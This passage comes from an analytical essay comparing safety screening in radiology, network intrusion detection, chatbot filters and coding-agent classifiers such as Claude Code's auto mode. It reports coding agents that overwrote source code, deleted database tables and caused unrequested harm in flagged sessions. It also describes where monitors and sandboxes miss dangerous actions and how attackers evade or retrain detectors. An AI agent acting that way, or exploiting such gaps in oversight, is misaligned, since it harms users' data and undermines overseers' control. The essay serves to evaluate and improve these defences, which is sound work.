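| Condition | Radiology | Network monitors | Chatbot filters | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written definition of the safe class | Partly; definitions differ | Rarely | Rarely; policies mostly describe harm | Partly; permitted tools and a sandbox |
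| Option to pass a case on | Yes, to a radiologist | Yes, but staff have little time | Yes, often to a larger model | Yes, to a second stage and sometimes the user |
| Independent later truth | Often, but slowly | Seldom | Seldom | Partly; effects are visible, intentions are not |
| Local sample before launch | Feasible | Easy for normal traffic, hard for attacks | Hard in less common languages | Feasible, but published samples come from developers |
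| No adversary who shapes inputs | Yes, in ordinary care | No | No | Only for the agent's own errors |

Network monitors usually lack even an imperfect definition of "normal". *IDSForge* (2026) points out that detectors trained only on harmless traffic compare a score with a threshold, so no one can tell directly what they treat as harmless. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) informally reviewed papers and guides that use standard datasets, and all but one accepted a single "normal" label covering email, browsing, streaming and downloads.

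Passing a case on helps only if the recipient has time and can judge it better. A radiologist expects to read most scans, whereas Axelsson's security officer also has other duties. In Claude Code, the user takes over after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This protects against an agent that keeps trying something dangerous, but not against a dangerous action that the classifier approves the first time.

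For coding agents, it is easiest to find out later whether a command was harmful when any harm would be visible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested, but one also overwrote source code and the other also deleted three database tables. Running such commands in a sandbox first and reporting their effects exposed both problems, and added about half a second to each permitted command. But a record of effects cannot show whether the user wanted a particular branch deleted.

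The true outcomes of cleared cases can also be unknown. Anthropic examined only real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and a model grader found serious, unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This is verification bias again, because the study didn't count harm in unflagged sessions.

A network would struggle to collect a local sample like those tuberculosis programmes use. At two intrusions a day, it would take 69 days to accumulate the 138 positive cases in the WHO design, and someone would have to determine whether each of 6.9 million events was an intrusion. For coding agents, Anthropic and OpenAI both measured unnecessary blocks on their own employees' work, so a hospital's or a bank's software team would be relying on a sample from another site.

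Radiology's biggest advantage may be that it has no adversary. Tumours don't change their appearance in response to the software, so a hospital can use last year's miss rate as a rough forecast. A network attacker can look for attacks the software misses and repeat them. When Atif and Ali altered attack records to resemble harmless traffic, XGBoost's sensitivity fell from 99.9% to as little as 45%, while its false alarm rate stayed at 0.6%. The alterations were simulated and may not all be possible on a real network.

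An adversary can also corrupt a local sample. Axelsson warns that attackers may gradually train a self-learning monitor to classify their behaviour as normal. A network that recalibrates on recent traffic might face this risk, though a hospital that recalibrates on recent scans doesn't.

### Defining the safe class or the dangerous class

Developers can define what is safe and refer the rest for review, or define what is dangerous and clear the rest. The choice matters most for inputs the developers didn't anticipate.

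Suppose a company introduces a new application that produces 1,000 of its 100,000 daily network events. On the same day, an attacker uses an unfamiliar method that affects two other events. A monitor that clears only known kinds of normal traffic would send all 1,002 events to staff for review, which takes a great deal of their time and may lead them to ignore the alarms. A monitor that clears everything except known attacks would send none of them, so it would miss the attack without any sign that something is wrong.

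Axelsson's review contains early evidence of both problems. In a large American evaluation, detectors based on signatures, or descriptions of known attacks, were much less sensitive to unknown ones. Their false alarms didn't rise to match, though Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless traffic had stayed the same. The detectors that flagged unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high for his hypothetical site.

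The second problem also arises in radiology, where a residual "normal" can include any disease that has no detector. Similarly, the rule set in the website study gave a score of zero to most harmless requests, but also to 80% of the attacks that bypass a login. With that rule set as its first stage, the system flagged only 29% of those attacks. A rule set that has never learned from attacks can still define the dangerous class if its rules describe suspicious features and it clears whatever matches none of them.

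A definition of the safe class can be too broad. A learned "normal" may include dangerous cases that resemble harmless ones, and a written definition may permit more than intended. Auto mode has a written safe class that allows edits within a project, and the independent test found many of auto mode's misses there. Anthropic reasons that people can review such edits through version control, which records every change to a project. That reasoning may not transfer to a project without version control, or to one where nobody checks the changes before they take effect.

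A sandbox transfers better because it enforces limits without having to recognise safe actions. An agent without internet access cannot upload a file from inside the sandbox, however unfamiliar the project is. The agent can still damage whatever the sandbox lets it edit, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that actions inside the sandbox never reach their reviewer. A team therefore needs to check what its own sandbox contains, just as a hospital needs to know which diseases its software can detect.

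Most practical systems combine the two approaches. Claude Code first clears a list of permitted actions, then applies more than 20 rules about dangerous actions to the rest, with a fast filter that leans towards blocking. Wrongly blocking a new harmless action does little harm, since the agent can usually find another way. When a network monitor or chatbot filter blocks a customer's legitimate connection or question, the customer has no such easy alternative.

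### Which lessons have evidence behind them

There is strong evidence that network monitors that work well in the setting where they were trained may not work well elsewhere. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), for instance, reports accuracies of 95% and 99.8% for models trained and tested on the same dataset, but below 40% for models trained on one dataset and tested on the other. There is some evidence of the same problem in chatbot filters across languages, though much of it relies on translated tests. For coding agents, the concern rests mostly on an analogy with radiology, because the published tests compare kinds of attack rather than different companies' projects.

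Direct evidence from tuberculosis screening supports choosing thresholds locally. Extending this advice to the other systems relies on analogy and calls for caution, because some industrial network detectors still performed poorly after being retrained on local data.

Random audits of cleared cases are also a borrowed idea. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 30,000 clean audits to claim that fewer than one in 10,000 approved actions is dangerous. Such audits could be a useful check on an agent's own mistakes, as long as the agent, its tasks and its permissions stay much the same. They would not limit the damage from an attacker who found a weakness after the audit.
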